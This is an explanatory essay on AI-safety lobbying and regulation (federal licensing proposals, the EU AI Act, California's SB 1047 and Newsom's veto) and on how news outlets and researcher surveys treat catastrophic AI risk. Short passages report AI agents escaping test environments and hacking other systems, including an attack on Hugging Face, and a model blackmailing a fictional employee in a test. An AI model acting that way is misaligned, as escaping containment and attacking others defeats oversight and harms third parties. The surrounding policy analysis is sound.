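In July Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline for a licensing law in September, but Congress never voted on it. President Joe Biden's executive order that October required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but not to get permission for them.

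Supporters of licensing compared powerful models to medicines and aircraft, which need approval before anyone can sell them. But licensing also lets officials decide who may build a model, and large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than new ones. Critics therefore suspected Altman of seeking protection from competitors.

IBM and Meta led a loose lobbying effort against strict rules, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. They presented AI as a business opportunity that America could lose to China. By the spring of 2024 some members of Congress had become more cautious about regulation. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had described himself as "freaked out" by advanced AI, now wanted to know exactly which harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act two years later, called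 licensing the wrong path. Both had heard a great deal from the industry, but Lieu's question was fair, and legislators might well have asked it without lobbying.

### Who paid for the advisers

Safety advocates also had wealthy backers. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of AI policy fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It funded them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which recruited the fellows. Critics told Politico that this network diverted attention from existing harms, such as biased software, to speculative disasters. They also said that licensing would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the foundation had links to both. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.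 Horizon said its funders did not place the fellows or direct their work.

Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund another group of AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

The critics were right that safety advocates had become an organised lobby. Mancur Olson described how hard it is for the public to organise. A rich donor can overcome this difficulty by paying the costs, but the donor then also chooses which of the public's many interests are represented. Unlike the tobacco companies that secretly financed smokers' groups, Open Philanthropy published its grants, but a voter would rarely have known who paid a senator's adviser.

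### The fight over foundation models in Europe

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its draft mainly regulated how AI was used. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's popularity then caught European policymakers off guard. The European Parliament went on to press for duties on the developers of foundation models.

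In November 2023, with negotiations nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing those duties with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. They wanted the law to govern applications, as IBM had recommended to the Senate. Mistral, a Paris start-up then about seven months old, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had both lobbied for this. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and held shares in it. President Emmanuel Macron openly sought exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, according to Chun and colleagues.

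The three governments worried that compliance costs would ruin Europe's few developers before they could compete with American ones. Their opponents replied that small companies building products on someone else's model can't inspect or repair the model, so a law that regulated only applications would make these companies answer for faults that only the model's developer could fix.

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December that kept binding rules in two tiers. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers whose models are trained with more than 10^25 operations must also assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report incidents. Chun and colleagues report that this threshold was a compromise between the Parliament's 10^24 and the Commission's 10^26. Open-source developers were exempt from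 much of the lower tier but none of the upper one, so Mistral won only part of what it wanted. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its best model without publishing the weights. Some members of the Parliament complained that they had made concessions to an open-source champion that was now working with a large American company.

The rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

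### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California on 7 February 2024. The bill's sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an early version of the bill, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others likely to match them on common benchmarks. Before training one, a developer had to certify that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards, including a way to shut the model down. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters much easier to cause, such as those from a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure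 that did at least $500 million of damage. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

Wiener changed the bill repeatedly, mostly to satisfy critics. By June it no longer mentioned benchmarks and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) said the cost threshold was meant to keep start-ups outside the bill's scope. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill's computing threshold was then roughly ten times what any existing model had used.

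The committee itself made the bill stricter in one respect. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers could get an exemption only by judging a model harmless before it existed. The committee agreed that this made little sense, but it responded by removing the exemption, so every covered developer would have to assess its models. It also required outside audits from 2028. To reassure open-source developers, it limited the duty to shut down copies of a model to copies the developer controlled.

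Anthropic obtained the most important change in August. Until then the attorney general could have sued a developer for careless safety practices alone, but the final bill allowed such a suit only if critical harm had happened or was imminent. This greatly weakened the bill, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024). Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which practices worked best, so the law should punish bad results and let companies find their own ways to avoid them. Wiener also dropped a planned regulatory division, as Anthropic had asked, and kept a smaller board.

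Start-ups and open-source developers got concessions too. Wiener exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model, which means training an existing model further. Government Technology's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* linked this change to complaints from the camp of Garry Tan, who ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Other August amendments replaced the penalty of perjury with civil liability, and "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries.

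The final version of SB 1047 required developers of covered models to write and follow a safety plan, publish a redacted copy, pay for yearly audits and keep the ability to shut down any copies of the models they controlled. It also protected whistleblowers and required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

On 28 August the bill "squeaked by" in the Assembly, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. The first count was 41 to 9, and the bill needed 41 votes to pass the 80-member chamber. Members added votes later that day, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives the result as 49 to 15. The Senate approved the amended text by 29 to 9, according to the office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Only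 one senator had voted no in May, although the bill had become milder since then.

### The campaigns for and against

Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed the bill from February, and start-ups and their investors joined them in late spring, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that Y Combinator organised a letter from more than 140 companies. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. It also hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and friend of Governor Gavin Newsom, and Y Combinator hired a lobbyist with close ties to the governor, according to Garrison Lovely in The American Prospect.

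The Chamber of Commerce's coalition included groups with no obvious interest in AI. Opponents registered in June included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, a trade group for suppliers of roadworks equipment. Supporters included research groups, several small AI companies and the California council of the Service Employees International Union. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it would support the bill if Wiener amended it.

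AI developers disagreed about the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks, although Altman had proposed a much stricter system to the Senate the year before. Anthropic offered in July to support the bill if Wiener changed it, and in August Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, endorsed the bill that month, days after talking to Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI.

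Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill, and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi declared her opposition the next day. Lovely calculated that three of the eight, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had together received $4.2 million over their careers, including gifts from employees, from AI companies, their investors and software companies belonging to groups that opposed the bill. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley, so they would probably have received donations from the industry and had some sympathy for it whatever the bill contained. After the August amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged improvements but still found substantial problems.

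Scientists also disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. Li had just founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, but her criticisms resembled those of academics with no such tie. In September at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, according to Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred actors and film-makers did the same.

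### False claims on both sides

Y Combinator's letter falsely warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury requires knowingly stating something untrue, so a mistaken prediction about a model would not have counted. Brookings mentions a more reasonable worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the clause.

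Other critics claimed that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use of a model. The bill at the time required reasonable assurance, which did not mean full or practical certainty. Y Combinator also predicted that innovation would leave California because companies elsewhere would be exempt, but the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state.

The claim that SB 1047 would burden small start-ups was mostly wrong, since few could spend $100 million on training one model. Andreessen Horowitz argued that fine-tuning could bring a company under the bill whatever it spent. Brookings counts this as a misreading, but the June text did set the fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations with no minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, reaching that threshold would have cost about $30 million. This was too expensive for a small company at the time,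 but falling prices could eventually have brought small companies under the bill. The exemption for fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million removed that risk.

Li's warning that a "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI is harder to classify. Developers can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. By the time Li wrote, the bill limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but another clause still applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. The August amendments removed the ambiguity.

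Wiener also made a misleading claim. On 1 July he told the investors that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure. According to Brookings, the bill then still allowed suits over negligence before any harm, and Anthropic's amendment added that limit in August.

### The stronger objections

Open-weight developers had the most to fear from SB 1047. They publish a model's weights so that anyone can run and modify it, and they can't take the model back. The bill would have made them take precautions against harm from other people's modified versions, unless the fine-tuning exceeded a set threshold. The Assembly committee doubted that anyone could meet that standard. It cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. A leaked estimate put GPT-4's original training at 13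 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener replied that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks before release without overburdening open models. But Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from the best open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a future model could help someone build a weapon, a jury might well decide that publishing its weights was careless, so the bill could have prevented some open releases. Its supporters wanted that result for dangerous models, while opponents feared that cautious lawyers would also block harmless ones.

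The bill's thresholds were another weakness. Wiener defended the computing threshold as a way to exempt models that testers had already found unable to cause critical harm. But the Assembly committee acknowledged, as Newsom later did, that smaller models might become dangerous, and added that models above the threshold of 10^26 operations might prove harmless. It proposed letting officials adjust the threshold from 2027. The original benchmark clause would have covered small but capable models, but it would also have left start-ups unsure whether the law applied to them. No single threshold could have satisfied both the critics worried about small models and those worried about start-ups.

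The Chamber of Commerce objected to liability for misuse, arguing that blame belongs to the person who intends harm. Wiener answered that injured people could already sue careless developers under ordinary tort law, and that only the attorney general could sue under SB 1047. This was a good reply to claims about a flood of lawsuits, but the bill would still have added penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

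Many opponents thought Congress should deal with national security risks. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that California would become an outlier. The members of Congress claimed that the bill would bind developers to federal testing guidance that did not exist. Supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not make such guidance binding and that the federal standards agency had published some in July. A single national law would have been simpler, but Congress was not close to passing one.

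### How the wording moved the polls

Both sides cited polls. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, found 59% support for SB 1047 in July (*SB 1047 Survey*, 2024). The Chamber of Commerce promoted an August poll by the firm Bold Decision in which 28% supported the bill (Rosenblatt, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 2024). In September AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at George Mason University, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

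| Poll, 2024 | Who was behind it | Support | Oppose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 77% | not reported | The American Prospect |
| July | AIPI | 59% | 20% | AIPI |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision, promoted by the Chamber | 28% | 46% | Rosenblatt |
| Late August | AIPI | 70% | not reported | The American Prospect |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | 62% | 25% | AIPI |

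Bold Decision told respondents that the law would make "small startup companies" risk fines of tens of millions of dollars for ignoring "state bureaucrats". It added that such laws might drive jobs out of the state, and gave no argument for the law. An earlier question included an estimate that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, which is hard to believe in a state with about 18 million jobs. The Chamber said its wording came from the bill, but the bill's price threshold excluded nearly all small start-ups.

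AIPI's July question included an argument from each side, but it described the bill as requiring safety tests and imposing liability for catastrophes, and few people would reject either. The September poll is the best of these polls because a critic helped write it. It described the duties, the new board and the attorney general's powers, then gave the case against the bill before the case for it. Supporters led by 37 points, while opponents had led by 18 in the Chamber's poll.

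The September lead shrank as respondents learned more. After further arguments from both sides, 54% agreed with supporters and 28% with opponents. When the poll also named prominent people and groups on each side, including Pelosi among the opponents, the figures were 48% and 33%. That question also contained new arguments, so it can't show how much the endorsements mattered.

Wording also affected whether respondents favoured federal or state action. Bold Decision's respondents preferred federal to state policy by 51% to 25%. In the September poll, 47% wanted California to lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% thought only the federal government should act. Few voters probably had a settled opinion of SB 1047 before a pollster described it. Most seem to have liked the idea of safety rules, but that gave Newsom little reason to expect voters to punish him for a veto.

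### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Besides objecting to thresholds based on size, Newsom (2024) complained in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about how AI was developing.

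Newsom's message contained none of the campaign's false claims. He also rejected two of the opponents' main arguments, agreeing that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and accepting that a California-only law might be justified. His position was closest to the argument that IBM had made to the Senate in 2023 and the Chamber had repeated in Sacramento, that governments should regulate uses of AI.

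That argument fits hiring software better than catastrophic risk, because someone seeking help with a weapon could use an ordinary chatbot. The point about small models is a better reason to widen a bill than to veto it. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, added that its safeguards mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. Newsom's request for better evidence was more reasonable, given how little anyone knew about models ten times larger than those in use.

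The campaign's influence on the veto is hard to measure. The Chamber of Commerce, which calls itself CalChamber, listed the veto among its major policy wins in its newsletter (CalChamber, 2024). By its count, Newsom vetoed 21 (41%) of the 51 bills it opposed that reached him that year and signed the other 30. He vetoed about one in six bills overall. The difference suggests that the Chamber has influence, but it also tends to oppose expensive and controversial bills, which a governor might reject anyway.

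Newsom had doubts before the start-ups' campaign peaked. In May he warned that excessive regulation could put California in a perilous position, and in September he told a technology conference that SB 1047 might have a chilling effect on open-source AI. He signed more than a dozen AI bills that month, most aimed at known problems such as deepfakes, which is consistent with the reasons he gave for vetoing SB 1047.

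Lobbying helped to weaken the bill but did not stop the legislature from passing it. Opponents then needed only to persuade the governor to veto it. An override would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, five more than the bill had received, and the legislature had not overridden a veto in over forty years.

Opposition from Pelosi, Li and other respected figures probably made a veto easier to defend. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely traces how Pelosi cited Li and the members of Congress, and how OpenAI then cited Pelosi. But there is no public record of why Newsom vetoed the bill, and nothing like the tobacco companies' internal memos. The campaign may have tipped a close decision, or he might have vetoed the bill without it.

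On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li as one of the experts who would advise the state on frontier AI. Their work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations.

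## How the news has reported AI risk since 2022

In the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, popular news sites published about six times as many articles on AI as in the six months before, and more of them dealt with danger. Critics have since accused journalists of dismissing warnings of catastrophe, of taking them too seriously, and of repeating whatever AI companies tell them. Surveys of AI researchers help test these complaints, because balanced coverage is misleading only if experts largely agree.

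### What the articles contained

Before ChatGPT, coverage of AI was mostly favourable. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, summarised the research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. In a 2018 study of British outlets, nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found that newspapers treated AI mainly as business news and quoted very few critics. A review of 30 studies also found that coverage was mostly positive and emphasised economics.

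News coverage of AI increased after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, and a larger share of it referred to danger. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 articles published in the six months on either side of the launch by 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The study used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

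Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. Many of the new worries were about everyday harms such as email fraud and cheating in exams. But the share of sentences describing a broad or unspecified threat from AI also doubled, to almost 30%.

Warnings of catastrophe were still a small part of the coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to identify the 16,312 articles that reported harms from AI and sort the harms into categories. About half of these articles described harms to society, such as lost jobs and election deception. Only 7%, or about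 1,200 articles, mentioned existential risks such as human extinction and loss of control over AI. That is under 3% of the whole sample. The estimate is rough because GPT-4o often disagreed with the researchers' own labels and most articles behind paywalls were missing.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of six countries, found a related difference in how American outlets covered AI safety. Outlets on the right wrote about extinction and loss of control, while those on the left wrote about unreliable chatbots with weak safeguards. Outlets on the right also covered the misuse of AI more than others did, partly because they worried about people making chatbots "woke".

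In climate coverage, by contrast, the newspapers that reported the science least accurately all leaned right. Conservative readers may therefore be more open to warnings about AI than they were to warnings about the climate. But the American comparison included only about 460 articles from right-leaning outlets, so it is weak evidence.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less hype than critics had claimed. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change and reported on struggles between governments, companies, experts and citizens. They also tended to present AI's arrival as inevitable and only its direction as undecided. Magalhães argues that this served the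 big technology companies, because readers rarely heard from people who wanted to stop the technology altogether.

None of these samples runs past October 2024, so they don't include the increase in coverage in 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the two companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Major newspapers covered the dispute, including the Los Angeles Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

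### Three complaints about the coverage

Before this burst of coverage, Shakeel Hashim warned in *The media reckons with AGI* that newsrooms might be repeating their mistakes on climate change. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of mental tasks. Hashim argued that journalists had responded to James Hansen's 1988 testimony about global warming with decades of false balance. He wrote that many journalists now scoffed at AGI as a marketing stunt, although the people trying to build it were sincere. He acknowledged that these people might be wrong, but he wanted reporters to take the possibility of AGI seriously, cover it much more and examine what governments were doing about it.

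His account of climate coverage is not quite right, because balanced stories were defensible in the early 1990s, when the cause of the warming up to then was still uncertain. Newspapers failed more clearly when they kept publishing such stories after the evidence had become much stronger. So climate coverage is a useful warning for AI reporters only on questions where the evidence is similarly strong.

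Hashim had a stronger argument about marketing. Companies benefit when people think their products are powerful, so some suspicion was reasonable. But marketing doesn't easily explain why employees would resign in protest, or why 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. AGI has also become harder to dismiss as science fiction. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years.

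The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes nearly the opposite complaint in *The AI Doc's Falsehods And False Balance*, her Techdirt review of *The AI Doc*. In this 2026 documentary, a father-to-be asks experts whether AI will destroy the world. She argues that the film creates false balance by giving Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts human extinction, the same standing as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. She also objects that the film did not tell viewers about some interviewees' more extreme proposals. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI has proposed a 20-year pause.

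Weiss-Blatt makes useful factual corrections. One interviewee said that Anthropic's model Claude had learned on its own to blackmail a fictional employee. She replies that the researchers had put the model under strong pressure and gone through hundreds of prompts to get that result. She also disputes a claim that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI, since laws on consumer protection, discrimination and privacy already apply to AI.

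The charge of false balance is weaker, because it holds only if the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side. Weiss-Blatt makes this look plausible by introducing Yudkowsky as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction, but he also co-founded a research institute devoted to the dangers of advanced AI. Prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio share his concern about catastrophe, though not his certainty. The charge would have been much harder to make against a film that paired Li with Hinton.

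Nielsen thinks the main fault in AI coverage is that journalists follow the industry's lead and often take its claims at face value. He accepts that some stories dwell on killer robots, but argues that research shows coverage as a whole is largely positive. Most of that research, he notes, predates ChatGPT, and results from Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that coverage has become less positive since. They also found that executives and political leaders became more prominent in the coverage, so the industry may still have a large influence on what reporters write about.

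In 2026, industry sources were issuing some of the most alarming warnings, which complicates Nielsen's complaint. Reporters can repeat these warnings as carelessly as product announcements. The key points at the top of the Los Angeles Times article credit "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" with estimating a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". In the article itself, only Hubinger gives this estimate, and it covers the next ten years. Readers who saw only the key points would have thought the danger was closer and more people had endorsed the figure.

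### What AI researchers believe

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals how likely it is that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question therefore also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

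AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). A minority of very high estimates raised the mean. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Individual answers in that survey ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

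Only about one in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 responded. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one researcher who had ignored an earlier invitation suggested that busy senior researchers were likely to do the same, so more of the responses would come from junior ones. People who already worry about catastrophe might also be more willing to take part.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, addresses this second concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median among people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines was 5%, the same as among all respondents. Committed activists are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but nobody can be sure what the researchers who didn't respond would have said.

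A more basic objection is that these numbers are guesses. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were performing a careful risk analysis. The answers to two similar-sounding questions in the 2024 survey also give reason for doubt. Researchers thought there was an even chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they gave 2098 as the date when all occupations could be automated. Grace agrees that there is little reason to think the forecasts are very reliable, but argues that they still matter because they refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

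*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Its results seem to contradict those of the AI Impacts survey, but the two surveys used different questions. Asked an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, Portfolio reports. One of the team summarised the survey in Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and concluded that they were not. But someone can think that AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and still name misinformation as their main worry. AI Impacts' respondents also worried more about other dangers. 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought this about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

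Studies define "catastrophe" differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds. They thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single large hurricane can cost that much. When the experts had to choose their top three concerns, only 27% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

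| Survey | Date of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment | AI Impacts |
| University College London | Summer 2024 | Over 4,000 | 4% | 3% named existential risk as their main concern | AI Impacts, Portfolio |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Median 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment | Portfolio |
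| MIT | Late 2025 | 272 | Expert panel | 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 | – | 64% found a major risk from self-improving AI within five years at least somewhat plausible | Playtech |

Reporters can make the same survey answers sound quite different. Playtech reported in its headline on the Cybernews survey that almost 40% of researchers wanted to slow the development of advanced AI. Sandle (2026) apparently described the same survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, but reported that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. Both figures can be accurate, since the second includes researchers who wanted to stop development. Nearly half of the researchers also expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

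### Where balance is fair

Whether coverage of AI is falsely balanced depends on which question an article addresses. Experts come closest to agreeing that catastrophe is worth worrying about at all. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. An article would mislead readers if it gave equal weight to the claim that serious researchers consider the whole subject a fantasy. These results support Hashim's complaint more than Weiss-Blatt's, although 78% is well short of the 97% of climate scientists who agree on the cause of global warming.

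AI researchers disagree about how likely extinction is. An article that quotes only one researcher who expects disaster and another who considers it very unlikely summarises their views poorly, because most researchers fall somewhere in between. It would help to add the median and spread of researchers' estimates, with a warning that the numbers are guesses. The Czech technology site SMARTmania did something close to this in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. It reported interviews in which one AI researcher put the chance of extinction at about half. It also said that the interviewers admitted their sample was unrepresentative, and gave the results and response rate of the AI Impacts survey for comparison.

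Researchers are also divided on what to do. AI Impacts asked them what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. A bill also raises questions about cost, enforcement and which level of government should act, and computer scientists have no special authority on those questions. An article about whether Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047 could therefore fairly give both sides similar space.

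But reporters covering a bill also have to describe what it contains, which they can check. Readers who saw the false claim about jail terms under SB 1047 beside a supporter's denial would not have known whom to believe, but a reporter could have settled the matter by reading the bill. Quoting both sides on what a bill says may do more harm than quoting two scientists who disagree about extinction.

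### Companies as sources, subjects and customers

Climate reporters could usually find experts at universities and public agencies who did not depend on oil companies for data or a salary. AI reporters have more trouble finding independent experts, because AI companies employ many of the leading researchers and know most about what their own models can do. A journalist may therefore end up quoting two people from the industry who disagree. Surveys don't entirely solve the problem. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts' sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier AI companies, because their employers now publish less in the places where AI Impacts recruits.

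AI companies have also become customers of news publishers. OpenAI has paid to use articles from the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times and News Corp, among others. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported in 2024 that the News Corp deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times has an opposing interest in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which it filed in December 2023 over the use of its articles without permission, but it later licensed its work to Amazon.

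Editors could be reluctant to upset a developer that has a deal with their publisher, or too eager to criticise one that their publisher is fighting in court. The conflict of interest is most direct in stories about copyright. A law requiring developers to publish a safety plan would hardly change what they pay for news, so publishers have less reason to care whether it passes.

Charities also pay for some AI reporting. Tarbell funds fellowships and grants for journalists who cover AI, and its backers have included Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also paid for AI policy fellows in Congress. Hashim was Tarbell's grants director, as noted on the page carrying his article, so when he called for newsrooms to expand their AI coverage, he was calling for more of the work his employer funds. Other donors support reporting with a different emphasis. The Pulitzer Center, for example, has paid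 journalists to investigate how police forces and welfare agencies use AI.

Weiss-Blatt raises a similar concern about *The AI Doc*. The film presents Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology as someone in the middle of the debate, but she points out that his organisation received $500,000 for AI policy work and messaging from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Viewers should have been told this, just as California voters deserved to know who was funding the campaign against smoking rules. But a grant doesn't make a warning false, and donors often choose people who already agree with them.

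It is hard to tell whether any of this money has changed what journalists write. Allaham and colleagues compared outlets by country and political leaning, but not by whether they had signed licensing deals. A good test would follow the same outlets before and after a deal, and check whether their coverage of AI changed more than coverage at outlets without deals.

### Effects on readers and legislators

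Content analyses can't show whether coverage changes anyone's mind. Allaham and colleagues justify studying the news partly by citing research on how it shaped opinion about other subjects, but they did not measure what readers of the articles they studied believed.

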